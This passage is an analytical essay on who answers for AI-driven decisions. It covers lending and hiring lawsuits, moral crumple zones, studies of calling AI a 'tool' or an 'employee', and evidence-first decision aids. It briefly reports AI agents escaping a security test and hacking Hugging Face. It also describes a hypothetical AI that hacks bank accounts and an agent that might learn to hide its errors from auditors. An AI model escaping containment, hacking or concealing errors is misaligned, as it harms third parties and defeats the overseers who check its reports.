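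The ruling is in tension with Brookings's advice on verbs. Brookings would say that the software "scores" and the lender "decides", which is close to what SCHUFA argued. The court protected the applicant by refusing to separate scoring from deciding so neatly. But the ruling is compatible with Brookings's other rule, because the court attributed the decision to a company and not to a program.

Suppose the bank buys its 8 per cent risk figure from an outside agency. The bank has probably made the decision if its officers read each file and often depart from the figure. But if they almost always follow it, the agency may have made a decision too, even though a score beside an application seems the most tool-like of the three designs.

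**Mobley v. Workday.** Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes hiring software, in 2023. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that it only supplies software to employers, who control their own hiring.

US employment discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday was an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She noted that a spreadsheet or an email program has no such delegated role. In May 2025, she gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the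 software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

The "agent" in this case is the company, Workday, in the legal sense, which doesn't require the software to have aims of its own. The word extends liability here, whereas critics of agential framing usually expect it to reduce liability. If the court had accepted Workday's description of itself as a software supplier, Mobley would have had to sue more than 100 employers separately.

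California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Defendants can still dispute causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and how much of the fault was theirs. If the night-shift nurses sued the bank in California, the bank couldn't argue that the software had acted on its own. In a negligence claim, it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a rule about uploads after midnight, which is very close to Matthias's argument. So the statute removes one defense but doesn't make anyone pay for harms that no reasonable person could have predicted. That would require strict liability, under which a defendant pays even without being at fault.

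Each of these disputes involved an identifiable company. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard proposal that also covers systems without one. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain use medieval English law on animals to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. New York City's chatbot, which told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips, counts as a Pomeranian, and the city is liable for its mistakes. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs stricter rules but still has an owner. Open models that thousands of developers copy and change are foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody controls or answers for are wolves.

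The proposal is right that ownership should be established before harm occurs. But a system can escape its owner's control and still have an owner. Farrar's example of a possible wolf is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a security test and hacked into the platform Hugging Face. Everyone knew whose agents they were, so they were more like a pit bull that had slipped its lead. Similarly, the bank would still own its lending software even if the software caused harm that managers never expected.

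### When "just a tool" moves the blame

Describing AI as a tool can also put responsibility on the wrong person. If the software is only a tool, then its user, such as a loan officer at a bank, made the decision. Suppose the officer has to clear 90 recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every five minutes. If checking the payslips properly takes 20 minutes per file, the officer can check at most 22 files but has to sign off all 90. If one of the other 68 turns out to be wrong, the bank's records will show that the officer signed it off, even though the officer had no time to check it properly.

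In an account published in 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' serious mistakes. Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

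MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* treats the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as a case where nobody could name a single culprit. The criminal courts, however, held only the safety driver responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable and charged the driver the next year. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

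Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver wasn't simply a scapegoat. They also criticised Uber for assessing the risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Someone in a moral crumple zone may have done something wrong, but it is unfair because that person takes a disproportionate share of the blame.

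SmarterArticles reports a study in which Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American office workers who regularly used AI for decision support. In one arrangement, the system made a decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one finance worker said. Workers wanted to know what would have changed the result and to have a way to record circumstances the system couldn't detect, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency.

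The researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems, the engineers who built them or the customers. They also chose the 16 workers for contrast, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It does show that a worker can be held responsible for a decision they had no power to make. Calling the system a tool in such a case would be inaccurate as well as unfair, since its user isn't deciding anything.

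Defenders of tool framing can reply that the makers of tools have legal duties. If the chain of a new chainsaw snaps and injures the user, the user can sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this explicit for software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses. Someone who loses a house purchase because of a wrongly refused loan would need another legal route.

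Calling AI "just a tool" doesn't excuse its maker in principle, but it makes the maker easy to forget. The usual remedy, naming a responsible person, can make matters worse. The MIT Sloan and BCG article recommends that companies name a human accountable for every decision. It also recommends that they "govern the system, not the agent" and share responsibility among its developers, the company that uses it and the people who defined its job. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility, and that courts and newspapers will look for the name first.

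The two recommendations are compatible if the bank holds each party responsible only for what it controls. An officer can fairly answer for a contradiction that five minutes' reading would have revealed. Whoever set the target of 90 files should answer for the checks nobody had time to make, and the vendor should answer for error rates it misreported. Under the delegation design, a named manager can't vouch for each of 3,000 automatic refusals a month, but can answer for whether anyone sampled them and what the bank did about the errors.

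### Software that gives an account

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to take part in accountability itself, both by explaining its conduct and by demanding explanations from other agents, human or artificial. Most research is instead about how people can hold a system's makers to account.

They borrow a three-phase description of accountability from the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans. First, someone tells another party what they did. The other party then questions them and debates the answer, and finally reaches a judgement and may impose a sanction. At the bank, an auditing program might detect that refusals rise sharply after midnight and ask the lending agent to account for it. The lending agent would supply the affected files and the factors that lowered each score. The auditing program could reject the explanation,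 suspend the agent's power to refuse night-time applications and send the cases to an officer.

For this to work, the lending agent would have to know in advance that someone might ask, and keep the right records. Cranefield and Oren expect accountability to help such systems improve and to spread good practice between them. They also think a rational agent would put more effort into tasks it could be sanctioned for, and could point out when circumstances beyond its control caused a failure.

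The proposal could make mistakes much easier to find, and the bank wouldn't have to settle whether the software has a mind. The auditing program found in a night what an officer might have taken months to notice. But a plausible account can be false. Cranefield and Oren discuss an old distinction between financial accounts, which an auditor checks against clear standards, and narrative accounts, which are meant to persuade people that questionable conduct was justified. A language model can easily produce narrative accounts, so the bank would need logs that the lending agent can't alter, and tests that change one fact in a file to see whether the stated reason holds.

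Sanctions are harder still. The threat of losing authority will influence the lending agent only if its training or design gives it a reason to keep that authority. It might then learn to hide errors instead of avoiding them. Even if the sanction worked perfectly as an incentive, the nurses might not feel that anyone had answered to them.

Cranefield and Oren also list remedies besides sanctions: correcting the error, compensating people for the harm and making sure it doesn't happen again. The lending agent could reopen the nurses' applications and help to change the rule. But it has no money, so the compensation would have to come from the bank, the vendor or one of their insurers. Cranefield and Oren deliberately leave aside accountability within the organisations that develop and use AI, so the bank and the vendor would still have to agree which of them pays.

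## What happens when the same work is labelled tool or employee

Critics of describing AI as an agent expect people to check an "AI employee" less carefully than an "AI tool", and to blame the "employee" when something goes wrong. Some management writers recommend the employee model anyway. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues that giving AI agents defined roles and regular evaluations makes them easier to understand and improves adoption. Experiments can test part of this dispute by giving people identical work and changing only what they are told about its source.

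### ALEX-3, Alex and the AI tool

The most direct test, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), found no significant effect on average. The study surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, most of them in the United States. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the analysis covered the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to look for errors planted in five job descriptions or budget documents.

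The documents didn't depend on the label, but managers read one of three introductions, chosen at random:

- **AI tool.** The manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool, having recently started to use it.
- **AI employee.** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. ALEX-3 had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee.** Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

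A manager can do badly by missing errors or by flagging things that are correct, so the researchers used a score called F1 that takes both into account. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them rightly. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 8/12, or 0.67. Recall, the share of errors found, is 8/20, or 0.40. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

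which comes to 0.50. A perfect review scores 1.

Managers could also ask for another reviewer. The researchers expected most managers to ask if it was free, so they had planned a second version with stakes. Nearly all managers did ask when it was free. In the version with stakes, managers who asked gained reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost tickets if they had caught more than half. Each manager divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

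| Measure | Tool label, all managers | Change with AI employee label, all managers | Change where the firm has no AI on its chart | Change where the firm has AI on its chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Asked for costly review | 46% | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59 | −2 | +1 | −9 |
| Responsibility given to AI | 14 | +3 | +2 | +8 |

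Across all managers, none of these changes was significant at the 5 per cent level. Based on the standard error, the average effect on F1 probably lies between a fall of 0.04 and a rise of 0.03, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

Managers did poorly under every label, finding only about 41 per cent of the errors, so calling ALEX-3 a tool would still have left most of them in place.

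### Where AI is already on the organisation chart

In the survey, 31 per cent of managers said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The researchers recruited these managers through a commercial network of experts, so the figures may not hold for companies in general. Companies that listed AI agents on their charts tended to be larger and were more often in technology or finance. Some used both labels, as about half of their managers said the company presents AI as a teammate and 76 per cent said it presents AI as a tool.

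The label seemed to affect these managers. When they believed that ALEX-3 had written the documents, their F1 score fell from 0.44 to about 0.37. Their recall fell from 0.37 to 0.30, so in documents with 20 errors a typical manager would have found six instead of seven. Requests for costly review rose from 50 to 72 per cent. The managers also assigned 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

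The same managers showed no such decline when they checked the work of Alex, the human employee. So the word "employee" can't explain the result by itself.

Wiles thinks that managers feel like the authors of what they make with a tool, and like the supervisors of what an employee makes. If people called a spreadsheet Steve, she tells HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, "at some point you might be convinced that Steve made a mistake". A manager whom the researchers interviewed works at a company with an AI agent named Kevin. When there is an error, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake, Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*

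The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes them as "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). But managers in this group typically caught well under half of the errors, and the experiment rewarded managers who caught that few for asking for help. By Wiles and colleagues' measure, the employee label raised the share of these managers' correct decisions about whether to ask by about 17 points. The managers may have been avoiding work, or they may have known they hadn't checked the documents properly.

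### How far to trust the subgroup

This result is weaker evidence than the average for all managers, partly because it comes from fewer people. If companies with AI on the chart were as common in the experiment as in the survey, about 190 of the 813 managers worked at one, or roughly 60 for each label.

Subgroup effects are also easier to find by chance. Researchers who divide a sample in four unrelated ways, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, have a 19 per cent risk of at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). Wiles and colleagues also split their sample by daily use of AI, industry and company size, though they did so to check whether these could explain the chart result. Researchers can guard against false alarms by announcing their comparisons in advance. The public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists the outcomes and the groups used in randomisation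 but doesn't mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers planned to split the sample this way.

Chance explains some of the results less well than others. The label's effect on requests for review differed by 25 points between the two kinds of company, nearly three times the standard error. For F1 the difference was 0.08, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.16. The differences in responsibility were not significant at the 5 per cent level.

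Even if the effect is real, the chart may not have caused it. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but the companies chose whether to list AI agents on their charts. Managers at companies that listed them were more often junior and used AI more at work. They may also have had good experiences with those agents and assumed that ALEX-3 was equally reliable.

The introductions differed in more than the label. In the "AI tool" version, the manager had produced the drafts with a new tool, while in the "AI employee" version, the AI had served for six months and the manager was not the author. Alex had also served for six months, so length of service alone can't explain the decline. But a company that calls its software an employee and still tells managers "you drafted this" might get a different result.

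The paper's March 2026 version is marked as preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version with the same main result, a decline of about 16 per cent that appears only where AI is already on the organisation chart. That figure is the fall in F1, since 0.07 is about 16 per cent of 0.44.

A summary of Kropp and colleagues' article in Harvard Business Review instead says that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors. This is probably a different measure, recall (the share of errors found), which fell by 0.071 from 0.37 in the March draft, or about 19 per cent.

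More importantly, the summary doesn't mention the subgroup. Neither does *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (Rogelberg and O'Donnell, 2026), so its readers would reasonably conclude that the label affects managers everywhere. The finding that managers shift accountability onto an "AI employee" is also limited to that subgroup.

Rogelberg also reports that the employee label made people more worried about losing their jobs, but in the March draft, the experiment had no significant effect on such worries. In the survey, these worries were more common in companies whose leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, but that is a correlation. The label also didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI, which counts against one of Fuller's reasons for using the employee model.

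### Sharing the blame with a partner

Another set of experiments seems to contradict the subgroup result. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to read about a bank employee who processes loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, but not which of them caused it. Participants then used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between the employee and the partner.

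Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else. The figures show how much responsibility the employee received:

| Mistake | Who judged | With a human partner | With an AI partner | Difference, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The employee | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7 |
| Falsified financial information | An observer | 51.4 | 64.6 | 13 |
| Wrong file numbers | An observer | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11 |
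| Loans too large to repay | The employee | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10 |
| Discrimination, repeated | The employee | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10 |
| Discrimination, repeated | An observer | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9 |

People gave the employee about 10 points more blame when the partner was an AI system. They did so for both serious and minor mistakes, even when it meant taking more blame themselves.

People don't always put most of the responsibility on the human. In the first experiment, people who imagined working with an AI system kept 48 points on average and gave it the other 52. Their views differed widely, more than those of people with a human partner.

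Nyilasy and colleagues think perceived autonomy explains the difference. In their view, people see an AI system as bound by its instructions, so they see the employee as the one who could have acted differently. In the experiment that tested this, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points of difference. But participants gave those ratings after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. How much of a mind people saw in the AI system did not explain the effect.

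These experiments were not preregistered, and they measured what people say about an imaginary mistake. A loan officer who could lose a job over a real mistake might be less generous towards the software. Both versions in the experiments described a team, and neither compared a tool with an employee, so the results can't show what would happen if the bank changed the label.

### Who chose the method

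People's judgements also depend on what the system does. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with 50 to 160 people each. In their story, someone asks an AI system to make money and the system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so they could fully blame both.

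When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62. When the user only asked for money and the AI chose the method, the user's rating fell to 51 and the AI's rose to 80. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

This suggests that if a bank's managers set only a target for defaults and let the software find its own method, people may well put more of the blame for an unfair loan refusal on the software, even though the managers chose to give it that freedom.

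When Carro and Lagnado added to the story a developer who had skipped safety tests, people rated the user as less of a cause but hardly changed their view of the AI. When they described the same system as two parts, a language model that directs an "agentic tool", the user's rating fell from 51 to 25. But they recruited the one-system and two-part groups at different times, so some of the gap may reflect who took part.

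### Earlier experiments on wording

Researchers tested the effects of wording before companies began selling AI employees. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and colleagues studied who gets the credit for art made with AI, after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,500. People who saw the AI as more humanlike gave it more responsibility. Describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how humanlike it seemed, which in turn affected how people divided the credit among the humans involved.

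Markus Langer and colleagues showed in 2022 that less colourful labels also affect how people judge a decision-making system. In two studies with 397 and 622 people, calling the system an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence" changed how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

Nanna Inie and colleagues got a different result in 2024, when they showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written with or without human terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the kind of product in combination with the kind of human terms used.

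*What's in a Name?* (Human Factors, June 2026) helps to explain why results on trust and acceptance vary. It distinguishes seeing an AI system as a teammate from hearing someone else call it one. In a survey of 751 employees who use AI at least weekly, those who saw it as a teammate were more accepting of it. In two further experiments, people assigned the label "teammate" saw more of a mind in the system than those assigned less collaborative labels, and seeing more of a mind went with greater acceptance. But among people who saw equal amounts of mind in it, those who had read "teammate" were less accepting on some measures.

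The label may therefore make the system seem more capable but also irritate people who think the word doesn't fit. The irritation is less certain because the label influences how much of a mind people see in the system, so people who give the same rating under different labels may have differed to begin with.

Participants in *Cracking the Case Together* (2026) who saw an AI system as a teammate or colleague felt more team cohesion. A bank can't assume that changing an AI system's job title will produce the same feeling.

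Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) found in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that, on average, people's reactions depend more on whether an AI system seems sentient than on whether it seems autonomous. The description of ALEX-3 gave it a position and a manager but no feelings. A more emotional description might have had a larger average effect.

### Why the results differ

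Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. For their main result, Wiles and colleagues compare an AI employee with an AI tool, while Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. So a manager could take less responsibility for ALEX-3's work than for a tool's, but more than for a human colleague's.

Some managers in Wiles and colleagues' study reviewed the human employee's work, which allows a rough check. At companies without AI on the chart, managers took about 7 points more responsibility for ALEX-3's documents than for Alex's, close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found. At companies with AI on the chart, they took about 15 points less for ALEX-3's. These estimates are uncertain, and another calculation in the draft puts the first gap at about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

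Still, the reversal is what we would expect from Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation. They suggest that their effect might reverse if people thought the AI had broad delegated authority. A place on a real organisation chart could give that impression, as choosing the method did in Carro and Lagnado's story. If so, people hold the human responsible while the software seems to be following orders, but less so once it seems to have a job of its own.

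Who is judging also matters. When the partner was an AI system, observers in Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment gave the employee 64 points, while people who imagined being the employee took 56. At the bank, a loan officer might feel less responsible for an "AI employee" and check its work less carefully, while customers and auditors still blamed the officer. Together, these effects would be worse for the officer than either alone, and would be one way to create a moral crumple zone.

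Most of these experiments recorded opinions about imaginary cases, and opinions may not predict behaviour. Wiles and colleagues instead measured how many errors managers caught. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a game in which people decided how much to contribute to a group with one member labelled either AI or human. The group's behaviour predicted how much they contributed, but the label didn't, although participants who played with the "AI" reported feeling slightly less pressure to conform. In both studies, the label had little or no average effect on what people did.

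The evidence supports a limited version of the critics' claim. The label can change how people divide credit and blame, and sometimes how much they trust a system. Some evidence suggests that calling AI an "employee" makes people check its work less carefully in companies that have already given AI a formal place, but there is little sign of this elsewhere.

### An experiment that could decide

A bank with many branches could test the main explanations by randomly choosing which branches list their AI lending assistant on the organisation chart. After three months, loan officers in every branch would check the same files, with the same planted errors. In each branch, half the officers would read an introduction saying that "the AI tool" had prepared the files, and half would read that "our AI employee" had. The introductions would otherwise be identical, including how long the bank had used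 the software and who had asked for the files.

Some officers would also see the assistant's true error rate, and others a notice saying that they would have to answer for any errors they missed. A further group would check files that a human colleague had supposedly prepared. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the bank should find |
|---|---|
| The name is enough to change behaviour | Officers catch fewer errors under "employee" in all branches |
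| The chart makes the name believable | They catch fewer only in branches that list the assistant |
| Companies that list AI were different already | Listing the assistant at random makes no difference |
| "Employee" suggests that the work is good | The effect shrinks when officers see the true error rate |
| "Employee" moves responsibility away from the officer | The effect shrinks when officers know that they must answer for missed errors |

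The researchers should record how long officers spend on each file and how many errors they catch, and ask separate groups of customers and auditors who is to blame for the errors they miss. This would show whether officers and outsiders disagree in real cases or only in hypothetical ones.

Judging by the spread of scores in Wiles and colleagues' data, such a study would need about 140 officers per label to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 0.07 in F1. Their subgroup probably had scores for about 55 people per label. Testing whether a fall of that size occurs only in branches that list the assistant would take about 1,100 officers in all, and more if officers in the same branch tend to work alike. The extra notices and the human comparison would add to that number. The bank could use copies of old applications, so that no applicant would lose a loan because of a planted error.

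## How a decision aid can leave the deciding to a person

A bank that wants loan officers to decide still has to choose what the software shows them and when. Recommendation-first design shows the system's answer first and then the reasons for it, while evidence-first design shows evidence for and against the options and leaves the conclusion to the person. Both can use the same model, and both are tools in Shneiderman's sense because the software only advises.

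### One application on two screens

Suppose Dana, a self-employed courier, asks the bank for £8,000 to replace a van. The model estimates an 8 per cent risk of default, and the bank's limit is 7 per cent.

| Step | Recommendation-first | Evidence-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The screen shows "refuse", with "short work history" as the main reason | The screen shows the application and the documents, without an answer |
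| 2 | The officer opens the file to check the reason | The officer reads the file and picks a possibility to examine, such as "Dana will repay" |
| 3 | The officer sees that Dana has been self-employed for only 14 months | The software lists the facts that count for and against repayment |
| 4 | The officer accepts the refusal or overrides it | The officer examines other possibilities, such as default or a smaller loan |
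| 5 | The software records whether the officer agreed | The officer decides and writes down why |

Dana drove the same routes as an employee for nine years before going self-employed, and the old payslips are in the file. An officer could find this with either design. But the reason stated on the recommendation-first screen is true, so an officer who checks it has no particular cause to read further. With the evidence-first screen, the officer has to judge how much a short work history matters in Dana's case.

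The software needs some way to work out which facts count for and against. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, it is

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If *h* is "Dana will default", a positive weight supports default and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose short work histories are 2.2 times as common among past borrowers who defaulted as among those who repaid. The officer might then see these figures:

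| Fact | Effect on the odds of default | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|
| Short work history | × 2.2 | +0.79 |
| Fairly high debts | × 1.5 | +0.41 |
| No missed payments in five years | × 0.5 | −0.69 |

If 5 per cent of all borrowers default, the odds start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 2.2, 1.5 and 0.5 gives odds of 1.65 to 19, or the model's 8 per cent. Le and colleagues also suggest that people should be able to discount a fact they consider unimportant. An officer who gives no weight to Dana's work history gets odds of 0.75 to 19, or 3.8 per cent, well below the bank's limit.

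The bank would want a written reason whenever an officer discounts a fact, because otherwise the officer could reach any answer by choosing which facts to discount. The calculation also assumes that the facts are independent. If people with short work histories tend to have high debts, the calculation partly counts the same thing twice.

### Evaluative AI and the pre-conclusive principle

Miller (2023) makes the main argument for evidence-first design, which he calls "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.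 Yet he thinks most decision aids behave like Bluster.

Explanations were supposed to solve this problem by letting people check a recommendation. Miller cites experiments in which many people paid little attention to them, and some became overconfident after reading explanations that contained no useful information. He also thinks explanations address the wrong question. They help a doctor work out why the software suggested melanoma, when the doctor needs to know what is wrong with the patient.

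Miller's alternative follows research on how experts decide. Experts usually think of a few likely possibilities by intuition and then look for evidence about each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees committed to an idea early and then looked for evidence against it.

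His sample screen for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and highlights the three most likely. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, the software shows that the lesion's colour, its position on the back and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working program that displays evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

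In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) includes the same idea among six principles for software that supports human reasoning. He says the software should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that people use it while they reason but draw the final conclusion themselves. This principle allows more designs than Miller's proposal does. The software could present arguments against the officer's view, simulate what happens if Dana's income falls by a fifth, or list questions that the officer hasn't considered.

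The principle is less clear about which conclusion the person has to draw. The bank's score design leaves the loan decision to the officer, but "8 per cent" is already a conclusion about risk. If officers must refuse everyone above 7 per cent, that score has the same effect as an instruction to refuse. A bank that wanted to follow Koon would have to remove the word "refuse" from the screen and also let officers depart from the limit.

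Miller thinks evaluative AI suits decisions with medium or high stakes that come up fairly rarely, where an accountable person has time to explore the options. Recommendations may still be best for decisions made at scale. Evaluative AI would therefore suit a mortgage or Dana's van better than thousands of small overdrafts. Miller also says evaluative AI doesn't help people decide whose interests matter and how much.

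### What the experiments found

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw evidence about all three price bands but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence for the band the model predicted, without being told which band that was.

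| Measure | Answer and evidence | Evidence on every option | Evidence for an unnamed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% | 54% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% | 41% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes | 18.6 minutes |

Hiding the model's answer seems to have been enough to stop many people from repeating its mistakes. Showing evidence on every option helped people keep using the model when it was right. People in the evidence-first group were also better calibrated, with more confidence in their right answers and less in their wrong ones.

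But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong half the time, so people gained more than usual by disagreeing with it. Compared with the recommendation, the evidence-first design led people to accept about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and reject about 7 more of every 100 right ones. At those rates, it would reduce errors only with a model that was wrong at least 24 per cent of the time, and would add errors with one that was wrong 8 per cent of the time. The rates might well change, since people who noticed that a model was usually right would probably trust it more, but the result can't be assumed to hold at a bank with a good model.

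Evidence can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price but the true price was high, and every participant in the evidence-first group chose medium.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who got a plain recommendation and people who used the evidence-first design. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present, with help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendation group took 29 seconds per puzzle on average, and the evidence-first group took 48.5. A loan officer who clears 90 files a day would clear about 54 if slowed by the same proportion.

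The designs did seem to affect how much evidence people wanted before saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

where H is the share of real themes that people spotted, F is the share of absent themes that they wrongly reported, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means that people accept weaker evidence. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered *c* by 0.19, and a recommendation with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The evidence-first design lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who were better at the puzzles were no less affected.

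A shift of 0.34 could matter a great deal in lending. In a hypothetical example, loan officers detect 60 per cent of future defaulters and wrongly suspect 10 per cent of good borrowers. If their threshold fell by 0.34 and their ability to tell the two groups apart stayed the same, they would detect about 72 per cent of defaulters and suspect 17 per cent of good borrowers. Among 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 would default, they would catch about 6 more defaulters and turn away about 70 more people who would have repaid.

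Benk and Miller's finding doesn't show that recommendations always do such harm. People in their experiment started out very cautious, so accepting weaker evidence made them less extreme. The difference between a plain recommendation and evidence-first design was also small enough to be due to chance, and nobody has shown that loan officers would respond like people solving word puzzles.

People may also not look at the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two source documents on the same screen, and most named these as the most useful information they had. They used the documents less when the system also gave a written explanation. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people could reach the sources only through links to outside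 pages, and they opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

This suggests that the bank should put Dana's payslips on the officer's screen rather than behind a link. It doesn't show that evidence makes decisions more accurate, because everyone in the experiment could open the documents.

### Making people commit first

A bank can also keep recommendations but delay them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that push people to think before accepting an answer. In one version, people made their own decision, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, and in a third, they had to ask to see it.

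These features reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though they didn't eliminate it. Miller notes that they made no significant difference to overall performance. They also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants tended to dislike the versions that helped them most, which casts some doubt on Miller's show of hands, since people may like the idea of a friend such as Prudence more than they like working with one.

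Committing first can also make experts stubborn. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use that advice, even though the AI was more accurate. A loan officer who has already written "refuse" may likewise look for reasons to stand by it.

### How good a reviewer has to be

The usual case for human oversight is that a person and a model will catch each other's mistakes. In 2024, an MIT study by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that the two together tend to do worse than the better one alone. *Material for Thought* (Andersson and Elmqvist, 2026) reports that the losses came in tasks where people chose between options after getting AI input. When people created something with AI, such as a piece of writing, the combination tended to do better, but only about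 a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

Suppose the bank's model recommends approval or refusal for 1,000 applications and gets 80 of them wrong. An officer reviews all 1,000. The result depends on how often the officer rejects wrong advice and how often the officer rejects correct advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, calls the first a *corrective override* and the second a *detrimental override*.

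| | Officer corrects 30%, spoils 4% | Officer corrects 50%, spoils 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 24 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations left | 56 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | about 37 of 920 | about 28 of 920 |
| Total errors | about 93 | about 68 |

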